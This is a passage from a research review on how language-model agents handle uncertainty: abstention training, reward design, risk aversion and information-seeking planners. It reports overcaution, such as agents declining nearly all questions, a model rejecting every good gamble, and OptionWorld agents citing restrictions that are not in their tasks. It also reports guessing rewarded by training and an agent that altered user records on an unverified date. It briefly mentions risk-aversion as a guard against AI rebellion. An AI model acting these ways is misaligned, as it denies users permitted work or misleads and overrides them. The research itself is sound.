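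Kang, Wallace and colleagues also used the effect to build reward models that give low scores to unfamiliar claims, a learned form of the pessimism in the previous section. They trained each reward model on answers written by a language model with the same knowledge. The language model's answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly false, so the reward model learned to associate those topics with low scores. Training with these reward models instead of a standard one raised the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in plot summaries.

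The test questions came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, so these experiments don't show that the default would carry over to another kind of task. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) provides a somewhat stronger test, with 1,000 questions about invented entities. Models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" declined about 97% of them, but prompting alone led models to decline 90%. Since every question was unanswerable, a model that always declined would have scored 100%.

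### How reinforcement learning can replace the default

Many models now learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining then earns no more than a wrong answer, so a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that evaluating models by accuracy also rewards unwarranted guessing.

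Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, the models declined at most 16% of unanswerable questions, and often none. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The three larger models declined 73% to 90% of unanswerable mathematics problems and 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although this training used only mathematics problems. The smallest model declined at most 4% of the mathematics problems and 35% of the factual questions.

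This is promising evidence that a default can spread to another subject. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical or scientific problems, so the larger models may have started declining factual questions in general rather than learning to recognise unanswerable ones.

In search agents, the labels alone don't determine the default. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (*To Answer or to Abstain*, 2026) trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B on questions of which 30% were unanswerable. When reinforcement learning started from the unmodified model, the agent declined 52% of the test questions. When it started from a version that had first learned from 5,000 example searches, the agent declined under 2%.

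One possible reason is that the training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. If the agent never declines to answer, training has no examples of declining to reinforce. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards that depend on how serious an error would be. If every sampled response is an answer, changing that setting shifts all their rewards equally, so it doesn't affect what the model learns.

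An agent can also learn to decline too often. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave an agent without the example searches a reward of just 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of questions. Early in training, an agent that rarely finds the right answer may earn more reward by declining, and if it then stops searching, it can't learn to search better.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this collapse for models that score 1 for a correct answer, lose λ for a wrong one and score 0 for abstaining. If a model is right half the time and λ is 4, answering every question scores −1.5 on average, so training makes the model less willing to answer. If the same internal setting affects every question, the model also becomes less willing to answer questions it would have got right. Once it rarely answers, it gets little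 feedback that could reverse the change, and the usual penalty for departing from the original model also weakens.

In experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped within ten training steps answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later began to answer again, but that was a single run. The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then withhold low-confidence answers when people use it.

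Another approach is to vary the reward for declining according to how often the model can answer each question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did this with an agent that had first learned from example searches. The change raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 56% to 66%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55% to 53%.

### New stakes in the prompt

A default learned under one set of payoffs may be wrong under another. With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or 80% when λ is 4. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained with one fixed penalty generally needs retraining for another. Stating the new penalty in the prompt would take much less compute than retraining, if models responded to it.

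*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. On a very hard exam, the researchers then applied the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, this cut GPT-5 mini's average loss, scaled by the size of the penalty, from 0.54 to 0.09, so the model's stated confidence was useful even though its decisions didn't reflect it.

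How often a model abstains can depend far more on the prompt's wording than on how confident the prompt requires it to be. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt told them to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

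Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered at least 93% when the prompt also included an instruction unrelated to abstention, "Keep your reply to a few words."

Larger models seem to respond somewhat better. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted abstention in all four models it examined. These results are consistent if models use their confidence to decide whether to answer but apply the wrong cutoff.

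Making a model more capable may not be enough to correct this. Liu and colleagues tested tool-using agents and found that how well an agent abstained was largely independent of how well it completed tasks.

### Unfamiliar inputs and missing facts

A network that reverts to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs should be cautious only if training made caution the best answer to give without using the input, and only if the network detects that the input is unfamiliar. It can fail to detect this even when the input looks obviously strange to a person. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained on only one kind of data discards the information that would distinguish it from other kinds. If every training image is a medical scan, for example, learning what makes an image a scan doesn't help the network in training. In one of their tests, a detector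 set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits from outside its training domain. Keeping features from a network trained on broader data solved the problem.

A familiar input can still be missing a fact that a planner needs. A grid with a "?" is an ordinary puzzle to a language model, and a search that returns one customer looks like many other searches. Such inputs don't necessarily weaken the network's internal signal, so reversion to a constant gives no reason to expect caution. GPT-5 more likely avoided the "?" cells on Map 1 because of what it had learned about such puzzles, or because it was asked for a safe path. Conversely, a complete map in a bizarre format could trigger a model's default even though no fact is missing.

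## Does caution trained in one setting carry over to others?

Most direct tests use gambles with stated odds, such as a choice between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. Preferring the $40 is risk aversion, not a conservative default, because the model already knows everything relevant. A model that turns down every such gamble could still send a robot into an unmapped area if it didn't notice that the area was unmapped. These tests therefore apply only by analogy to how models handle unobserved states, but they do show whether caution persists when the task, stakes or format changes.

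### Seeing danger and acting on it

A model that acts boldly may accept the danger, or it may have failed to see it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two by having models rate the danger from 0 to 100 as well as decide what to do. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six models from 2025:

- In the drone task, the model steers across a grid while a hidden wind pushes the drone off course. A cautious model spends more of its moves correcting course and fewer flying forward.
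- In the triage task, it watches a synthetic patient's vital signs and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Underestimating the urgency has a larger penalty than overestimating it.
- In the investment task, it divides money among assets with low, medium and high volatility while market conditions change.

For each task, Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious to boldest, and fitted a curve that gives the expected category at each level of perceived danger. The curve's average height is the model's risk attitude. Suppose two models both rate a flight's danger at 70, but one mostly corrects its course and the other mostly flies on. The second model is bolder, so its curve is higher at that point. The curve's slope is the model's sensitivity, or how much its decisions change as it perceives more danger.

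Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. If the order in each task were random, the chance of some five models matching this well would be less than 1 in 2,000. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most cautious of the six in triage and investment but the boldest with the drone, so its results in the first two tasks would have been a poor guide to its behavior in the third.

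A stable order is also a weak form of consistency, because all six models could become much bolder in a new task without their order changing. Their order of sensitivity to danger did change between tasks, so a model that reacts strongly in one may react weakly in another. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, so the ratings may reflect how it went rather than what they believed while flying. The drone measure would also count a model as cautious if it moved up and down because it was lost.

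In all three tasks, the model cannot observe something that matters, such as the wind, so this study comes closer to testing caution about unobserved states than most others in this section. But asking the model for a danger rating alerts it that there may be danger.

Rewording a question can also change a model's risk attitude. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found risk aversion in all twelve models tested on an investment task, but the models' preferences were inconsistent across prompts.

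### Steady without being cautious

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on choices between two gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely changed their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, while conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, often changed theirs. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference.

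The reasoning models were consistent but not cautious. They mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, as a risk-neutral agent would. Among the leading models, the correlation with a risk-neutral agent's choices was 0.86 or higher for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones.

In another version, the models saw a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes instead of the odds. The conversational models' choices changed a lot, the leading reasoning models' choices changed moderately, and most of the smaller open reasoning models were less steady. This version is closer to a planner's usual situation, since few maps come with exact probabilities.

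The study by Ge and colleagues doesn't test pessimism about limited evidence. Suppose an option has a 5% chance of a severe loss. A list of 20 independent outcomes has a 36% chance of containing no such loss, and a model that takes that list at face value will treat the option as safe. A pessimistic learner would rate the option lower because 20 outcomes are so few. The study compared the models with an agent that maximises average payoff, so a model would get no credit for that caution.

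### A side effect of alignment training

Training can also make a model more cautious in areas it wasn't meant to cover. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models available in early 2025. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest replies. The examples taught good conduct, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, and did not teach the models how to gamble. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

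The effect was largest in Mistral 7B, which had received little prior alignment training. In an earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), 98% of the fully trained Mistral model's answers described it as risk-averse. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change.

This caution was not always useful. Ouyang and colleagues had the Mistral models read companies' earnings calls and score how much each company would invest. The average score was 0.124 before the extra training, 0.050 after training on harmlessness alone, and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. The last model's scores no longer predicted what companies invested. Scoring almost every company near zero is closer to the constant solution in the previous section, which ignores the input, than to careful weighing of the evidence.

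Ouyang and colleagues describe each model's risk preferences as remarkably stable, but their results show less stability than that. When they multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models' original ranking explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in the new one, depending on the task. One of their questions is also ambiguous. It offers a 33% chance to "win two and a half times the amount you bet", and otherwise the bet is lost. If the winner also keeps the original bet, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model should bet everything. If not, each dollar loses about 17 cents on average, so it should bet nothing. Some of the apparent differences in risk preference may therefore come from models interpreting the question differently.

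### Knowing the rule but not applying it

A model can handle risk sensibly in a simple gamble and fail to do so when the gamble is part of another task. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, showed this with six models from 2024. The models answered questions with four options and could refuse for a score of 0. The prompt stated the points for right and wrong answers:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Average for a blind guess | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
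|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | −5.75 | 89% |
| +1 | −4 | −2.75 | 80% |
| +4 | −1 | +0.25 | 20% |
| +8 | −1 | +1.25 | 11% |

In an extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. On very hard science questions, the models still refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues removed the question but kept the scoring, so that the models simply decided whether to pick one of four boxes, the same models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

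The models could therefore work out that a bet was bad, but they often didn't do so while answering a question. Wu and colleagues got better results by using separate prompts to have the model answer the question, estimate its confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer, this raised GPT-4o's score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 is a perfect score. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt did not reliably help.

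Splitting the work also made the models more cautious when they should have guessed. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, the average score on the science questions fell from 0.34 to 0.30. Some refusals at high stakes were wrong too. In one example, a model with 95% confidence refused to answer because the penalty of 8 looked too large, although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

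These models are old, but the newer ones that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested (see the previous section) also ignored stated penalties. A planner with the same problem would correctly compare a crossing with a detour when given the numbers, but would never make that comparison while drawing a route.

### Training on small gambles

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. The argument is that a system with bad goals would then prefer a fairly safe, modest payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing far more by rebelling. But developers can afford to train a system only on small gambles, so its caution has to carry over to enormous ones.

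Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does. Their target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a rule under which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The utility of gaining x dollars is

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

For a 50/50 gamble between $100 and nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.684. The sure amount with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. An agent that follows the rule takes a sure $39 over the gamble but takes the gamble over a sure $37. The same calculation gives the sure equivalents of other gambles:

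| Gamble | Average payoff | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 |
| 50% chance of $1 billion | $500 million | $69 |
| 10% chance of $100,000 | $10,000 | $11 |
| 75% chance of $600 | $450 | $138 |

The agent never values a 50% chance of a prize at more than about $69, however large the prize, so it turns down small chances of enormous prizes. It would still take the 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

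Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, and tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% with fine-tuning on worked answers, 52% with preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and 39% with activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. They found similar effects in four other small models.

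This is a large change from training only on small prizes. But Zhang and colleagues say it isn't consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe, and repeated decisions make the problem worse. If a model makes the safe choice 70% of the time and each decision is independent, it makes five safe choices in a row about 17% of the time.

Some of the test questions may also be easier than they look. One medium-stakes question offers a choice between a 14% chance of losing $70,000 with an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and a 22% chance of losing $70,000 with a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Under CARA, a $70,000 loss is so bad that the size of the gains hardly matters, so the right choice is the option with the smaller chance of loss. A model could get such questions right by always picking that option, without having learned CARA.

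Evidence on steering is mixed. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one form of steering changed what models chose, how they perceived risk and what they wrote about it. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama.

Prompting seems less durable than training in at least one comparison. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested ways to make models follow a chosen utility function. According to the project page, prompts and examples moved the models toward it, but the effect weakened on new gambles, and only further training gave a stable result.

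### Training a character instead of an answer

Zhang and colleagues changed the size of the numbers but kept the format, a menu of options with stated probabilities. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the caution also survives a change of format. They used 8 to 13 first-person statements to describe the kind of agent the model should be, instead of showing it correct choices. One statement begins "I am risk-averse, not timid", and the set also includes the CARA formula.

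The training works as follows:

1. The "student" model, without the description, writes responses to open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one.
2. A "teacher", which is the original model with the description in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of those responses.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student comes to act as though it always had the description.

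The student never practises on menus of gambles with numerical odds. Dhoot and colleagues compared it with models trained on such menus using Zhang and colleagues' methods. In four tests, they changed the format by putting the decision inside a larger task, having the model act through a software tool, replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", or asking how much of a budget to risk. A fifth test offered gambles that the CARA rule accepts but an over-cautious agent rejects.

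The table shows the percentage of choices that follow the CARA rule. "Best menu-trained" is the highest average among the three comparison models.

| Model | Four new formats: untrained | Four new formats: best menu-trained | Four new formats: character-trained | Original menus: character-trained | Good gambles: character-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 57 | 90 | 54 | 97 |
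| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 50 | 95 | 39 | 98 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47 | 85 | 77 | 86 | 59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 83 | 75 | 91 | 0 |

On the two Qwen models, character training did far better in the new formats than any of the comparison methods, which scored between 46% and 57%. On the Gemma models, the best menu-trained version outperformed character training. The comparison somewhat favors character training because Dhoot and colleagues picked the best of twelve descriptions for each model, although they did so before running the new tests.

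Differences in the training data may explain part of the reversal. The menu-trained Qwen models learned to calculate in a separate reasoning mode, which Dhoot and colleagues switched off for these tests, while the Gemma models learned to write their calculations in the answer. On the budget question, the typical response was 9 tokens for the main fine-tuned Qwen models and more than 700 for their Gemma counterparts. The Qwen models may have lost their caution because they could no longer calculate, rather than because the question looked different.

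A similar difference may explain why the character-trained Qwen models did much worse on the original menus than in the new formats. The menu test told every model to think briefly and return only its choice, but the new tests did not. The character-trained Qwen models wrote long calculations in the new tests, typically 2,000 to 4,000 tokens on the budget question. This can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers scored about 85% on the menus, but it suggests that the students' caution depended on being able to work out the answer at length.

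### Caution that ignores the odds

The clearest warning in the study comes from the character-trained version of Gemma-4-31B. It chose correctly every time in three of the four new formats, where the cautious option was correct, but it also rejected all 64 good gambles. When asked how much of a budget to risk, it always answered zero, usually in two tokens. It had apparently learned to choose the safe option without calculating anything.

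The student became over-cautious during the training that copied the teacher's behavior into it. The written description was not the cause, since it warns against timidity and the teacher accepted every good gamble. A test with only bad gambles would not have revealed the over-caution.

The caution also carried over unevenly to other stakes. Gemma-4-31B's character training raised the share of choices that follow the rule from 23% to 81% when the gamble was over computing time. For lives saved, the share stayed at 15%, and for a user's money it rose only from 21% to 26%. Some of this was intended, because under the description the model should be cautious with its own resources and follow the user's preferences about the user's resources. But a household robot or a file-managing agent mostly puts other people's property at risk, so a developer who copied this description might get a model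 that is cautious about the wrong things.

Character training changed other preferences too. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B chose a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one in 33% of questions. After training on the risk-averse descriptions, it did so in 68% to 78%. Training on an unrelated character raised the figure to 53%, so the method probably caused part of the shift. In a planner, a preference for sooner rewards could work against caution, since checking before acting and taking a detour both delay the reward.

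### What nobody has tested on unobserved hazards

These experiments changed different things, and in all of them the model had some indication that there was a risk:

| Study | What changed | What the model knew about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The task | That it should rate the danger |
| Ge and colleagues | Order, wording and how the odds appeared | The odds or a list of past outcomes |
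| Ouyang and colleagues | The subject, from good conduct to investing | The odds or past returns, in most tasks |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether the bet came with a question | The points for right and wrong answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | The size of the stakes | The odds and payoffs |
| Dhoot and colleagues | The format and what was at stake | The odds, in numbers or words |

Risk aversion could still help a planner that has a rough idea of the odds. In the crossing example from the first section, with penalties of 5 for the detour and 100 for a hazard, a risk-neutral planner takes the detour if the chance of a hazard is above 5%. If each unit of penalty counts as a dollar, a planner that follows the CARA rule takes the detour if the chance is above about 3%. When the hazard penalty rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% for the risk-neutral planner and roughly 1 in 430,000 for the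 CARA planner.

But both planners need to estimate the chance. If the description omits the cell and the planner assumes that the floor continues, it estimates the chance as zero and crosses, however risk-averse it is. Training on stated gambles teaches a model how to act on a probability it is given, but not to notice when it needs to estimate one.

None of these studies trained a planner to be careful about unobserved states in one setting and then tested it in another. The closest result is Shi, Zhao and Song's finding that models trained to decline unanswerable mathematics problems also declined factual questions (see the previous section). Those models only had to withhold an answer, whereas a planner has to find another route or check the unobserved state.

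Researchers could test this directly by training a model on maps with "?" cells, where the prompt gives the chance and severity of a hazard. They could then remove the question marks, raise the stakes, or replace the floor plan with a set of folders in which the model has not checked whether a backup exists. Changing one thing at a time would show which change makes the model less cautious. Some maps should have no detour, like Map 2, and some should have unknown cells worth crossing. Otherwise, a model that behaved like the character-trained Gemma-4-31B could get a perfect score by refusing every crossing.

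## How can a planner stay cautious without getting stuck?

A planner that refuses every crossing avoids hazards but may never reach its goal. Short tests miss much of this problem, because waiting looks prudent until a deadline passes. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) therefore tested six AI systems as personal assistants in runs of 60 simulated days.

Each of the eight simulated users has 24 problems, such as an insurer that lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The agent has to find the problems itself in daily events and records, and it can contact only one party per day. Five of the six systems start each day in a new conversation with only their saved notes, reminders and feedback. An agent succeeds if it resolves the problem in time or preserves an option that the user would otherwise lose. The systems succeeded on 24% to 62% of the problems.

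Language models proposed a main cause for each of 1,936 failures, and people checked every label against the record. In 366 cases (18.9%), the cause was what Zhang and colleagues call self-restriction, in which the agent justified waiting or stopping by citing a condition or ban that was not in the task.

| System | Self-restriction, share of classified failures | Self-restriction, share of all problems |
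|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 29.8% | 16.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 0.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's low figure is less certain than the others because the model ran in different software and the reviewers could not identify a cause for 39% of its failures. The category also includes only restrictions that an agent stated. Agents that passed up an opportunity without giving a reason are counted in another category, so the true share of over-caution may be higher.

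In one run, Qwen tried to request a rent review on day 19, a week before the deadline. The system rejected the request with a message that the procedure did not match the evidence. Qwen guessed that a second record was missing, although nothing in the message called for one, and saved a note to retry "after a companion entry." On day 24, it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived.

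A conservative default is supposed to last until evidence shows otherwise, but Qwen made its caution depend on evidence that nobody was going to send. Saving the guess as an instruction made this worse, because the note did not record that the condition was a guess. Qwen could handle a real wait, since in the same run it waited for a daily quota to reset on another matter and retried the next day.

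In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an older model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly banned contact with the relevant party. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials. Rewording the note without changing its meaning raised this to 8, while correcting it to ban only commitments, not questions, raised it to 60. In 360 control trials with a genuine ban, the model never attempted contact. It could follow a precise restriction, so the false note caused the low inquiry rate.

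A planner can act while remaining cautious. In one case, a user's records gave conflicting figures for weekly availability, 24 hours and 35. DeepSeek noted the conflict and waited for the office responsible to become available. GPT-6 Astra obtained the user's permission to submit a correction request that left both records intact, which protected the user's position before anyone knew which figure was right. In two other runs, however, Astra acknowledged that nothing showed which of two dates was correct, then changed the records to one of them anyway.

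### When a look is worth its price

In the earlier crossing example, the planner could cross an unknown cell, with a penalty of 100 if the cell was hazardous, or take a detour with a penalty of 5. Suppose it can also inspect the cell first for a penalty of 1, then cross if the cell is clear and take the detour if it is not. At a 10% chance of a hazard, the average penalty for inspecting first is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

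| Chance of a hazard | Cross | Detour | Look, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 5 | 5.5 |

Looking is the best choice if the chance is between about 1% and 80%. Outside that range, one outcome is so likely that looking rarely changes whether the planner crosses or takes the detour. Looking also suits a planner whose odds may be wrong, because the total penalty can never exceed 6, compared with the 5 that a fixed conservative default always incurs.

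Looking is worth less when the sensor is unreliable. Suppose the chance of a hazard is 10%. If the sensor misses a fifth of hazards, looking averages 3.4, which is still better than the detour. If it misses half, a clear reading lowers the chance of a hazard only to 5.3%, which is still above the 5% break-even. The planner should then take the detour whatever the sensor shows, so it gains nothing by looking.

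A planner also has to consider the harm that checking could do. Opening a door to check for a fire can feed the fire. By contrast, a drone with a backup trajectory can explore with almost no downside, because it can fly toward unknown space while keeping a safe stop available.

### Making the model run a test first

Language-model planners often skip the look. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, make it a compulsory step. Each round of their method, InfoSeeker, goes as follows:

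1. The model reviews what has happened so far and plans actions whose only purpose is to gather information.
2. The agent carries them out.
3. The model summarizes what the results show.
4. The model plans the task with that summary, and the agent carries out the plan.

If the task isn't finished, the next round begins. For example, if a robot arm always lands one unit to the right of where the model sends it, InfoSeeker moves the arm to a few positions, detects the offset and corrects for it.

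Fang and Ke compared InfoSeeker with four other planning methods on tasks where something differed from what the model would expect. The table gives success rates within 100 steps, with the best rate among the other four methods in brackets.

| Hidden problem | Gemini Flash 2.0 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm has a constant offset | 80% (6%) | 22% (12%) |
| Robot's direction controls are reversed | 46% (18%) | 44% (8%) |
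| Paint container is already dirty | 80% (60%) | 78% (76%) |
| Paint tubes have the wrong labels | 14% (6%) | 36% (10%) |
| Unknown inventory, one stack of blocks | 62% (22%) | 34% (20%) |
| Unknown inventory, several stacks | 34% (36%) | 26% (50%) |

The 74-point improvement in the paper's abstract matches the first result for Gemini, but most of the other gains are much smaller. With several stacks of blocks, InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative. Both models are now old, and newer ones may run such tests without a special procedure.

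Warning a model that something may be wrong helped much less than making it check. When Fang and Ke gave the other methods the same warning on the single-stack task, the best of them improved only from 22% to 28%.

InfoSeeker has no fixed list of hypotheses, so the model can propose a new explanation when a test gives an unexpected result. But it can find only what its tests reveal. For example, moving an empty arm would not expose a fault that appears only under a heavy load. Fang and Ke also report that the summary step sometimes produces misleading conclusions, which the planner then uses. The tests in these simulations could do no damage beyond using up steps, but on real equipment, somebody has to make sure that each test is safe.

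### Several hypotheses instead of one

A planner must consider more than one possibility before it can decide whether to look for more information. In *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He et al.), a language model proposes the possibilities and a separate solver chooses the actions. For a vague request such as preparing a kitchen for a party, the model first suggests which objects the user may want, then where each should go, and then where any hidden ones may be. It gives each alternative a confidence, and multiplying the confidences along a branch gives the weight of that complete hypothesis. The solver simulates sequences of actions and observations under many hypotheses and picks the best next action, which may be to open a cupboard and look inside.

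After each observation, the system deletes the hypotheses that the observation contradicts. Suppose it assigns a weight of 0.8 to the mug being in the dishwasher and 0.2 to it being in the cupboard. If the dishwasher is empty, only 0.2 of the weight remains. This is below the threshold of about 0.3, so the system prompts the model for new hypotheses and divides the other 0.8 among them. The system can therefore still add the true state if the original list omitted it.

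Tang and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4.1 on 300 simulated tasks in kitchens with up to 29 closed cupboards, drawers and other spaces. It outperformed every method they compared it with, and the best of those methods succeeded about 40% of the time. The planner did substantially worse when it kept only the most likely hypothesis. The variant with the lowest success rate gave all the hypotheses to the language model and let it choose the action without the solver.

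The system requests new hypotheses only when an observation contradicts the old ones. Looking in a cupboard can show that a guess about the mug's location was wrong, but it can't show that the user wanted glasses instead. A wrong guess about the goal can therefore persist however much the system searches. The tests also included no hazards or sensor errors, so they show that the system searches efficiently under uncertainty, not that it behaves safely.

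*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program, instead of the language model, to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The model sees only the current probabilities, not the history behind them. One test was a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening for the tiger loses 1 but identifies the correct door only 85% of the time.

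After one sound, opening the door that seems safe gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second matching sound raises the probability that the door is safe to 97% and the average reward to +6.7, so listening again is well worth the penalty. When GPT-4o saw only the latest sound, it never listened a second time, and it opened the safe door in 32 of 40 games. Both results were the same when it tracked its beliefs in words. When it received calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times per game on average and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games.

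This is weaker evidence than it looks. In a second batch with the same settings, the version with calculated probabilities succeeded in 21 of 25 games (84%), close to the 80% that GPT-4o achieved without them. On a larger network-attack task with 64 possible hidden states, the differences in return were too small to distinguish from chance. Chattopadhayay and Halder also ran only two of their six planned comparison methods.

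This method is the most vulnerable to a missing true state, because someone has to list every possible state in advance and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. The program flags any observation that is impossible under its model, but such an observation may never occur, even when the model is wrong. Suppose there is a tiger behind both doors, which the model leaves out, and each sound is equally likely to come from either side. Half the time, the first two sounds match, and the program becomes 97% sure that one door is safe. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

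A language model's own reasoning often contains assumptions that could serve as hypotheses. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) extract these assumptions and arrange them in a decision tree. Each branching point is an assumption about the environment, and each path ends in an action. Their system, Planner-Composer-Evaluator, scores each path by how likely its assumptions are, how much the action would help and how much effort it would take.

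Seo and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks in which several agents work together but see only part of their surroundings. With each of three language models, it had a higher success rate than methods in which agents message one another frequently to reduce uncertainty. People who worked with it also found its communication more efficient and trustworthy. But the tree can branch only on assumptions that the model wrote down. An earlier section described an agent that deleted a payment card from one app and assumed that no other app stored it. The agent may never have stated that assumption, in which case the tree would have had no branch for it.

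### Permission to quit

Sometimes the agent can neither gather more information nor find a safe action. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt can get agents to stop in such cases. The researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. Every request was harmless but left out something important.

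One prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. Another required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit if it had a safe action available or could safely find out more first.

In one example, a user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Without a quit option, the agent used the first one. When the prompt allowed quitting, the agent noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. It stopped and asked only when given the detailed prompt.

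On average, the detailed prompt raised safety by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The prompt that only allowed quitting raised safety by 0.17. The table shows how much models differed under the detailed prompt.

| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.21 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
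| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models rarely quit. Across the six proprietary models, most of which quit more often, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10.

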